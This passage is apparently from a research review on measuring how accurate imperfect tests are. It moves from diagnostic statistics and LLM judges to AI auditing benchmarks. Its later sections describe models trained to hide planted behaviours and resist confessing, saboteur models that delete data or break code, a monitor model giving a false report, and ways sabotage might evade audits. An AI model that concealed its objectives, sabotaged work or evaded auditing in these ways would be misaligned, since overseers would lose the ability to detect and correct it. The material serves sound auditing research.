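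All four prevalences fall within the range from the patients' follow-up, so the follow-up cannot show which model is right. There is strong evidence that culture misses many infections, but the share it misses could be a quarter or two fifths. The conclusion that the discarded test was underrated is more secure, because its estimated specificity is well above 73% in every model. Despite the uncertainty about culture, *Burden and Risk Factors of Melioidosis in Southeast Asia* gives its sensitivity as 60.0% without mentioning that the figure came from a model.

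### Leptospirosis

Leptospirosis is a bacterial disease that can cause anything from a mild fever to organ failure. The usual reference is the microscopic agglutination test (MAT), in which technicians mix a patient's serum with live bacteria and look for clumps, a sign of antibodies. Thai researchers had counted patients as infected if either MAT or blood culture was positive, an any-positive composite. In *Fool's Gold* (2012), Limmathurotsakul, Turner and colleagues came to doubt this reference because some patients who were negative on it were positive on several other tests.

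The data came from four studies with a total of 1,652 patients. MAT had a sensitivity of 86% to 96% against the composite, but a high figure was almost guaranteed because MAT was part of the composite. The latent class model estimated a sensitivity of 49.8% for MAT, 10.5% for culture and 55.5% for the two combined. The specificity of a rapid antibody test was 70.5% against the composite and an estimated 96.2% under the latent class model.

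The published percentages allow a rough check of the model's estimate. They imply that 90 patients had a positive culture and that MAT was positive in 45 of them. If culture gives no false positives, all 90 were infected and MAT detected half of them, which matches the estimate.

But patients with a positive culture may be more likely than other infected patients to test negative on MAT. The bacteria are in the blood only during the first week of an untreated infection, while antibodies can take several weeks to reach a level that MAT detects. If so, both the rough check and the model, which assumed that errors by culture and MAT were unrelated, would underestimate MAT's sensitivity.

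A second blood sample, taken about two weeks into the illness, helps with this problem, but a third of the patients did not provide one. Among those who did, the model estimated MAT's sensitivity at 70.3%, with a wide credible interval from 44.1% to 91.5%. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues note that an earlier study of patients with positive cultures found a sensitivity of 76%. As expected from the biology, sensitivity rose after a second sample, which suggests that much of MAT's poor performance came from testing too early.

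There are other reasons for caution. Two of the four studies, with 785 patients between them, used only culture and MAT, so the model could estimate the tests' accuracy only by assuming it was the same at every hospital. The combined analysis also took its priors from separate analyses of the same four datasets. This may have made the intervals too narrow, although the researchers report that other priors made little difference.

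Latent class models in other studies have rated MAT much more highly. Spirochetes Unwound's *Not so golden* (2012), a blog post about the Thai study, mentions an estimate of 98.2% by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Diagnosis of Leptospirosis* (2015) and *Diagnosis of Human Leptospirosis* (2022) also give higher figures:

| Study | Tests compared with MAT | Sensitivity of MAT |
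|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 2012 | Culture, PCR and two antibody tests | 49.8%, or 70.3% with a second sample |
| CDC, 2003 | Rapid antibody tests | 98.2% |
| *Diagnosis of Leptospirosis*, 2015 | Two antibody tests | 77.4% on first samples, 85.4% with second samples |
| *Diagnosis of Human Leptospirosis*, 2022 | Two antibody tests | 83.3% on first samples |

The studies differed in their patients, sample timing and the strains of bacteria used in MAT, any of which could explain part of the gap. The choice of tests may explain another part. In the three studies with higher figures, the tests compared with MAT also detect antibodies, so all of them are likely to miss a patient who has not produced any yet. A model fitted to such tests tends to classify that patient as healthy, so its hidden class is closer to "has antibodies" than to "has leptospirosis". Only the Thai study included tests that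 detect the bacterium itself.

Despite the Thai findings, MAT on two samples remains the reference among antibody tests, according to *Diagnosis of human leptospirosis*, a 2024 meta-analysis.

### Defining the hidden class in advance

Two recent studies treat the meaning of the hidden class very differently. *Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test for Clostridioides difficile* (2025) concerns a bowel bacterium that many people carry without being ill. Some strains have the gene for a toxin, and the study defines infection as the presence of the toxin itself. The model has four classes instead of two: no bacterium, a harmless strain, a strain with the toxin gene, and toxin present. The researchers specified in advance which tests detect the bacterium, the gene or the toxin, so the model does not have to count a positive gene test as an error when a patient has the gene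 but no toxin. The model leaves out the doctors' diagnoses, which could then serve as an outside check.

*Optimization of stool culture protocol in a tertiary hospital in Bangkok, Thailand* (2026) uses a simpler model with two classes, "infected" and "not infected", to compare four culture methods for salmonella. All four require live bacteria to grow in the laboratory. If the bacteria in a sample have died, every method will miss the infection, and the model cannot detect the error. The results can still help a laboratory choose among culture methods, but they are weak evidence about how many infections culture misses.

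### What researchers report

Most published applications have had less support than the melioidosis study. In the 2014 review, *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard*, 61% of the 64 studies assumed that errors were independent, and 28% gave readers no way to check the model. The review also notes that readers often had too little evidence from outside the models to judge the conclusions.

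In 2017, Kostoulas and colleagues published STARD-BLCM, a reporting checklist for Bayesian latent class studies. It adapts the general STARD checklist, which is designed for studies that have a reference standard. Under STARD-BLCM, researchers should say what condition the hidden class is meant to represent and describe the model, including any dependence between tests. They should also justify their priors and report whether other reasonable priors change the results.

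Good reporting lets other people test a model's assumptions, although following a checklist does not make them true. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues published their melioidosis data and model code, so another team was able to try a different dependence structure 13 years later and found that it fitted better.

### What an audit would need

The most convincing of these studies combined tests that fail for different reasons. A melioidosis culture can fail because the patient has taken antibiotics or has few bacteria in the blood, while an antibody test depends on the immune response. In an audit, several AI judges reading the same transcript would be more like several antibody tests, which can all fail for the same reason. The leptospirosis researchers also kept the people reading each test from seeing the other results.

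Having hundreds of patients also helped, but the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends more on the number of infected patients. The campylobacter study had almost twice as many patients as the melioidosis study, but only about 65 of its patients were infected, so its interval for the sensitivity of culture was wider (20 percentage points compared with 17). If five in every 200 candidate causes are real, an evaluator would need about 2,600 candidates to have 65 real ones.

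Outside knowledge about the tests can make up for some of the missing data. Both Thai studies relied heavily on the fact that culture almost never gives a false positive. Keddie's doctoral thesis (2024) took a more general approach, with priors for each test drawn from meta-analyses of earlier accuracy studies. Auditing methods do not yet have a comparable body of studies on natural behaviours.

For claims about prompts, evaluators may be able to find an equivalent of culture. A prompt edit that greatly changes how often a behaviour occurs over many runs should rarely confirm a false cause, provided the edit changes nothing else important. Evaluators could then count how many of these confirmed causes an auditing method accepts, as in the rough check on MAT, although this would measure the method's sensitivity only to strong causes.

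## Experiments on AI judges that make errors

Researchers have tested several of these formulas on language models that judge whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better, and have compared the verdicts with human labels. An LLM that grades audit reports does much the same job, so the experiments show how well the formulas handle grading error.

### Estimating a true rate from a flawed judge

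The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which gave the prevalence in the earlier correction example, dates from 1978. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen designed it to estimate how common a disease is from p, the share of people who test positive on an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator is the test's J. This formula uses a test of known accuracy to estimate how common something is, whereas the Gart–Buck correction estimates how accurate an index test is. In an audit, the formula could estimate the share of reports that really match the reference. Suppose an LLM grader accepts 90% of the matching reports and rejects 80% of the others. If it accepts 48% of all reports, the estimated share that match is (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 40%.

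In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the estimator to AI judges. They measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those measurements, unlike the published interval for the anal cell test.

The first simulation used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Such a judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates models above 75%. For most values of true accuracy, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

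Lee and colleagues then used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they estimated the win rates of six models, using a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

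An evaluator could also ignore the judge and estimate the rate from the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a J of at least 0.71 for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human-only estimate, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

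### Getting more from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects estimates based on a judge's grades without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose there are 500 audit reports and people grade a random 100 of them. The LLM grader accepts 48% of the other 400. Among the 100, it accepts 48 reports and people accept 40. PPI subtracts the difference of eight percentage points from 48% and gets 40%.

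A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human result instead and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's acceptance rates on the two sets of reports. The fraction depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones, so a useless grader has almost no influence.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They also included maximum likelihood and an "efficient influence function" estimator, which are as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Their variance formulas give these approximate standard errors for the example, with a true share of 40%:

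| Method | Good grader (0.90/0.80, J = 0.70) | Weak grader (0.60/0.60, J = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human grades alone | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.063 | 0.27 |
| PPI | 0.046 | 0.068 |
| PPI++ | 0.039 | 0.048 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does badly with the weak grader because it divides by J. A chance error of one percentage point in the grader's acceptance rate moves the estimate by 1.4 points when J is 0.70 and by 5 points when J is 0.20. Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity. With the good grader, PPI++ is about as precise as 160 human grades alone.

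Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pairing and human labels for 10% of them. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. The Rogan–Gladen 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a win rate that must lie between 0 and 1. The intervals from PPI++ and its two equivalents averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

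Even so, these judges seem to have added nothing. A standard 90% interval based only on the 41 to 49 human labels would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a maximum likelihood method that makes estimates from small samples slightly more accurate. The method restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe AI answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Fitting the model separately to answers on which the judge was more and less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. If the plausible range is wrong, the estimates will have some bias.

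### When error rates differ between models

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does have one advantage over PPI++. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the calibration and test sets contain different shares of correct answers, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI and PPI++ become biased in that situation. Calibrating a judge once and reusing the result for every model, or a grader once for every auditing method, is therefore justified only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same across those models or methods.

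Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma was really the more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The estimates of its lead, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
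| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The shared correction made the wrong result worse and still gave an interval well away from zero. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other judge had 0.18 and 0.53. Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to use. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated its lead.

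Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one does not make sharing safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

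### Judge errors that depend on the transcript

A judge can treat two agents differently without knowing which is which, because the agents produce different transcripts. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' transcripts with expert labels. Three judges had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the transcripts, but 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they note that it does not prove length itself caused the drop.

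They derive the error that results from correcting one agent's score with rates measured on other transcripts. Write Se₀, Sp₀ and J₀ for the judge's accuracy on the calibration transcripts, and Se₁ and Sp₁ for its accuracy on the agent's own. In large samples:

bias = [true rate × (Se₁ − Se₀) + (1 − true rate) × (Sp₀ − Sp₁)] / J₀

Suppose one auditing method produces long reports in which the grader often overlooks a match, so the grader's sensitivity is 0.60 instead of 0.90. Its specificity is still 0.80. If 40% of the reports really match, the grader accepts 36%, and the correction, which still assumes a sensitivity of 0.90, lowers this to 23%. A second method, with a true rate of 30% and reports like those in the calibration set, would be correctly estimated at 30% and rank above the first, even though the first is better.

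Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents of this kind. Correcting every agent with the same error rates biased the estimated success rates by up to 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and none of the 250 attempts ranked all four agents correctly.

One remedy is to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of transcript, but this requires many labels. With 48 groups based on length, task and tool use, 600 labelled transcripts were enough to score only 21% of the material. The average error was 18.8 points, and it was still 7.7 points with 4,800 labels.

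A random human check of 12% of the new transcripts reduced the average error to about two points. The method used, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), first uses the judge's verdict and features such as length to predict how a person would label each transcript. People then label a random sample. If each transcript had a one-in-ten chance of selection, the method adds ten times the prediction error of each sampled transcript to the total. This corrects the average even if the predictions are poor, for the same reason that retesting a random sample of agreements corrects discrepant analysis. In the four-agent simulation, AIPW kept the bias below 0.3 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time.

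These main results come from partly artificial data, so the size of the problem with real agents is uncertain. The formula applies to any judge whose accuracy varies with its input.

The evaluator also has to fix the number of human checks in advance, unless they use an interval designed to be recalculated as results come in. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each transcript, up to 3,000, it contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of runs. A *confidence sequence*, a wider interval designed for repeated recalculation, did so in 99.5%.

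### A check that flagged nothing

No correction works on a judge that never reports a problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review found 23 distinct defects in them. When p is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is Sp − 1, so the estimated defect rate is zero or negative.

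In a smaller review, the automated evaluation caught two of nine recurring problems, which the researchers described as a recall, or sensitivity, of roughly 0.2. If a check with that recall flagged defects in 10% of conversations, the true share of faulty conversations would be 50% with perfect specificity and 33% with a specificity of 0.95. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody had measured the check's specificity and the recall was the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of faulty conversations caught.

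The LLM judge had detected many of the defects. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the automated check passed all 220. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's scores. The judge's notes might have supported a correction if someone had measured how often they were right.

### How much a panel of judges adds

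Using several judges can make up for a weak one only if their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine LLMs from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the truth.

The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

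effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. The nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Kohli also tested conditional independence. He simulated judges that voted independently but had the same error rates as the real judges for each true label and each of three levels of human disagreement. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Human disagreement may be a poor guide to what LLMs find hard, so difficulty could explain more. The standard latent class model's independence assumption fails either way, because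 errors that cluster on hard cases also violate it.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is known, they were worth 2.0. The best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on RewardBench and on two more sets of sentence pairs.

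Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors much less correlated. The three pairs with the most similar errors each contained judges from two developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that judges' errors are independent, was right 70.7% of the time on the main dataset, slightly worse than a majority vote. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

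Ameur and colleagues simulated the effect of such correlations on the three-test latent class formulas. As the dependence between three judges grew, the average error in the estimated success rate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Having humans check a random 10% of the transcripts kept the average error below one point.

### Asking one judge ten times

Researchers often query a single judge repeatedly instead, because its answers vary. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) tested whether these repeated answers are independent. The judge decided whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, a task that resembles grading an audit report. Seven open-weight models each judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

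The models mostly gave the same verdict when they judged an answer again. On the 150 answers from the easier part of the benchmark, about half of which were correct, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula for effective votes, ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

A standard latent class model treats this consistency as accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted one to each of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and part of the benchmark, and checked its estimates against human labels. The 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (1 minus specificity) missed the correct value in all 42. The estimated sum of the two error rates was also too low every time, typically by 0.31.

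Their alternative is a *beta-binomial* model. The standard model assumes that a judge has the same chance of accepting every correct answer, and a lower chance, also fixed, of accepting every incorrect one. The beta-binomial model gives each answer its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution with one average for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. A judge can then be consistently wrong about an answer without this inflating its estimated accuracy. The model has one extra parameter, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer, and generally needs at least five verdicts per answer to estimate it.

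On the easier part of the benchmark, this raised the coverage of the 95% intervals (the share that contained the correct value) to 0.90, for both the false acceptance rate and the share of correct answers. On the harder part, coverage for the false acceptance rate was only 0.57. Most of the intervals that missed the correct value came from judges with a J of zero or below, which the model cannot represent.

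The better coverage also came with less precision. On the easier part, the average interval for the false acceptance rate was 0.53 wide, more than half the possible range. In simulations with ten verdicts per answer and a correlation of 0.75, a maximum likelihood version of the model still underestimated the total error rate by 0.10, and coverage was 0.56. The benchmark analysis used Bayesian priors, which may partly explain why it did better.

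A few human labels helped more when the judge was poor. For judges with a J of about 0.16, labelling five to seven answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 to 3 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled answers so that the share of correct ones was close to the true share. The labels did not improve the model's predictions of which individual answers were correct.

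### Grading audit reports

These results support using an LLM to grade audit reports, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, as long as people also grade a random sample of each auditing method's reports. PPI++ or AIPW can then combine the two sets of grades. Reusing one method's calibration for another is risky, because auditing methods differ in how long, detailed and confident their reports are. If the LLM grader's J is low, the human grades alone are about as good as the combination. With several LLM graders, the human grades can be used to pick the best one, which is likely to be more useful than counting the graders' votes.

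The human sample may need to be fairly large. In the example with 100 human grades and a good grader, PPI++ has a standard error of 0.039. A true gap of ten percentage points between two auditing methods' success rates would be less than two standard errors of the difference, so a comparison would miss it about half the time.

All these methods treat the human grades as correct, so careless grading would bias the result. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the coffee agent's conversations for defects, they disagreed on eight. In seven of those, one reviewer had missed a defect. Having two people grade each sampled report and settle their disagreements would reduce such mistakes.

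Even a perfect grader checks only whether a report matches the reference. Suppose the reference is wrong about the cause of 20 out of 100 behaviours, and an auditing method finds the right cause for all 100. A perfect grader would give that method a success rate of 80%.

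## Experiments in which the behaviour was planted

An evaluator can avoid most reference error by planting the behaviour. Laboratories similarly check instruments on spiked samples, to which they have added a known amount of a substance. But medical research suggests that a test can look more accurate on such cases than it would in ordinary use.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers can make the truth nearly certain by how they choose participants. In a case-control study, they recruit patients with confirmed disease to measure sensitivity and, separately, people without it to measure specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe disease is easier to detect, and healthy people rarely have other conditions that cause false alarms. The resulting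 distortion, called *spectrum bias*, arises when the people in a study are easier to classify than those who will be tested in practice.

Lijmer and colleagues measured its size in 1999, using 184 accuracy studies. According to the radiology review, case-control studies overestimated performance threefold. That figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = [Se / (1 − Se)] × [Sp / (1 − Sp)]

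A test with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.80 has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Tripling that ratio to 48 is equivalent to raising both to about 0.87. A threefold distortion is therefore smaller than it sounds, but still large enough to mislead.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 487 studies from meta-analyses that Lijmer's team had not used. Studies with severe cases and healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary patient groups. But only five studies had this design, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes 1, or no effect. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Studies with other case-control designs had odds ratios only 1.1 times as high as those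 of ordinary patient groups (0.4 to 3.4).

The problem may barely affect some tests. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of a DNA test, found about the same accuracy after leaving out four studies whose controls nobody had suspected of having spinal tuberculosis.

Researchers can also avoid the bias by drawing cases and controls from one group of patients with suspected disease. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tried this with patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. On average over 100 simulations, the estimates were close to those from the full group.

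Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies* that they had to recruit cases and controls separately to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school, because so few children have the condition being tested for. AI researchers are in a similar position because few natural behaviours have a firmly established cause.

### AuditBench

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. The result shows that audits can work, but it comes from one model, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

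AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the audits thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each of the 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The trained models then play the part of PRISM-4.

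Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. Those trained on documents did so about half the time. The researchers therefore added one of two kinds of training against confessing. The simpler kind trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing. The other, called KTO, also penalizes answers that confess. Two ways of planting and two ways of concealing give four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

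The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it narrowed its findings to at most ten predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then decided whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. Each model went through 16 audits per configuration, so each percentage below comes from 896 audits:

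| Tool added to plain chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | A second AI model writes many openings of documents, and the audited model continues them | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The audited model writes messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The second AI model writes the first words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
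| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of conversations that another auditing program has held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

When not automated, text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than plain chat (34.5% to 35.0%). The agent often failed to use them, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

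How researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all configurations, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and with the simpler concealment, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and with KTO. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two groups trained on documents. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of audits on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

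Some of the best results probably depend on the behaviour having been planted. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to reproduce them when asked to continue a piece of text. User sampling, in which the model writes as the user, exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers because it claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in its training data had done. A natural behaviour may have no concentrated set of training examples for these tools to bring out.

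The task also differs from an audit of a natural behaviour because the agent has to discover what the model does but not explain why. The 896 audits per configuration cover only 14 behaviours, so they are far from independent.

### Ten guesses and no innocent models

AuditBench's success rate resembles a sensitivity without a specificity, because every model has a planted behaviour. The agent is told this in its instructions and encouraged to finish with close to ten predictions. If it always made ten, and exactly one matched in each successful audit, only about 6% of its predictions would match the planted behaviour, even with the best tool.

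The other 94% would not all be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd behaviours that Llama already had, so an agent could correctly report one of these and get no credit. Planting can also create new behaviours by accident. After the first round of audits, the researchers found that some models were inventing the user's next message and replying to themselves. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, almost all from models trained with KTO. They traced it to an error in preparing the training data, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Planting therefore gives near-certain truth about one behaviour, but everything else the model does remains as uncertain as before.

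An evaluator could estimate specificity from AuditBench by asking the agent to accept or reject stated behaviours. Each model has one of the 14 behaviours, so the other 13 could serve as false candidates if the evaluator first checks that Llama does not show them anyway. That would give 56 real model-behaviour pairs and up to 728 false ones. But many of the false pairs would be easy to reject, because behaviours such as flattering everyone and inventing citations are very different.

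Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include benign models when they tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work. The saboteurs did things like delete data or break code when working for Anthropic. The two benign models were the starting version and a copy trained further on documents about Claude's intended values. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit setting, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

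The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is 29% to 100% for sensitivity and 16% to 100% for specificity. The specificity also depends on the cut-off. One benign model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and in a real audit the company would have followed up such warning signs.

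The automated agent did much worse without the human. Its overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually identified the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but minor misbehaviour by all five models across thousands of transcripts obscured this evidence.

That failure also shows how controls affect measured accuracy. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues note that, compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone. With better-behaved controls, the same automated agent would have appeared to catch all three saboteurs instead of one.

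The cases were still extreme, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide from an audit. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

### Traces left by the training

Planted behaviours can be unusual in a less visible way, because narrow training changes a model's internal activity even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, recorded the internal activity at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two. They then translated this difference into words. They also amplified it and added it to the planted model's activity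 while the model answered ordinary requests.

One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the difference added, it wrote about cake-baking methods instead. An AI agent that could see such results and send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

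The likely cause is overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model gains by keeping that subject active all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference, the models became worse at predicting their special training data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A tool that relies on these traces may therefore fail to detect behaviour that arose during broad training.

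Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much the method of planting matters when the behaviour stays the same. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They built 61 models, each with one of three harmless behaviours: believing the false baking facts, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might succeed more often on some models only because the behaviour was stronger.

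They also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of a model that already had the behaviour. One of the tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Its success rates differed greatly:

| How the model got the behaviour | Activation oracle success |
|---|---|
| Direct planting, average of all methods | 41.1% |
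| Direct planting during the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of a directly planted model, average | 16.3% |
| Student of a model planted by later preference training | 6.0% |

Preference training here means showing the model pairs of answers and rewarding the preferred one. The student models may be harder to interpret because they learned from another model's ordinary answers rather than from specially written examples.

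No planting method was easy or hard for every tool, behaviour and base model. Random variation in training does not seem to explain this, because changing the order of the training data made little difference in the models where Szablewski and colleagues tried it. The models had only about a billion parameters and the behaviours were trivial, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But an evaluator who had used only one of these planting methods could have concluded that the oracle was useful or nearly useless, depending on the method.

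### Damage from the planting

Narrow training can also make a model worse at other things. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two of the baking models that stated the false facts equally often. One chatted normally, while the other kept repeating itself. The paper also examines 80 models that another team had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. Their conversation quality was 86% of the original model's, and an AI judge could often tell their written reasoning from the original model's.

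Damage to a model does not always make it easier to audit. The logit lens is a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Among the 19 models that Wang and colleagues re-examined from Szablewski's collection, it revealed more about the behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

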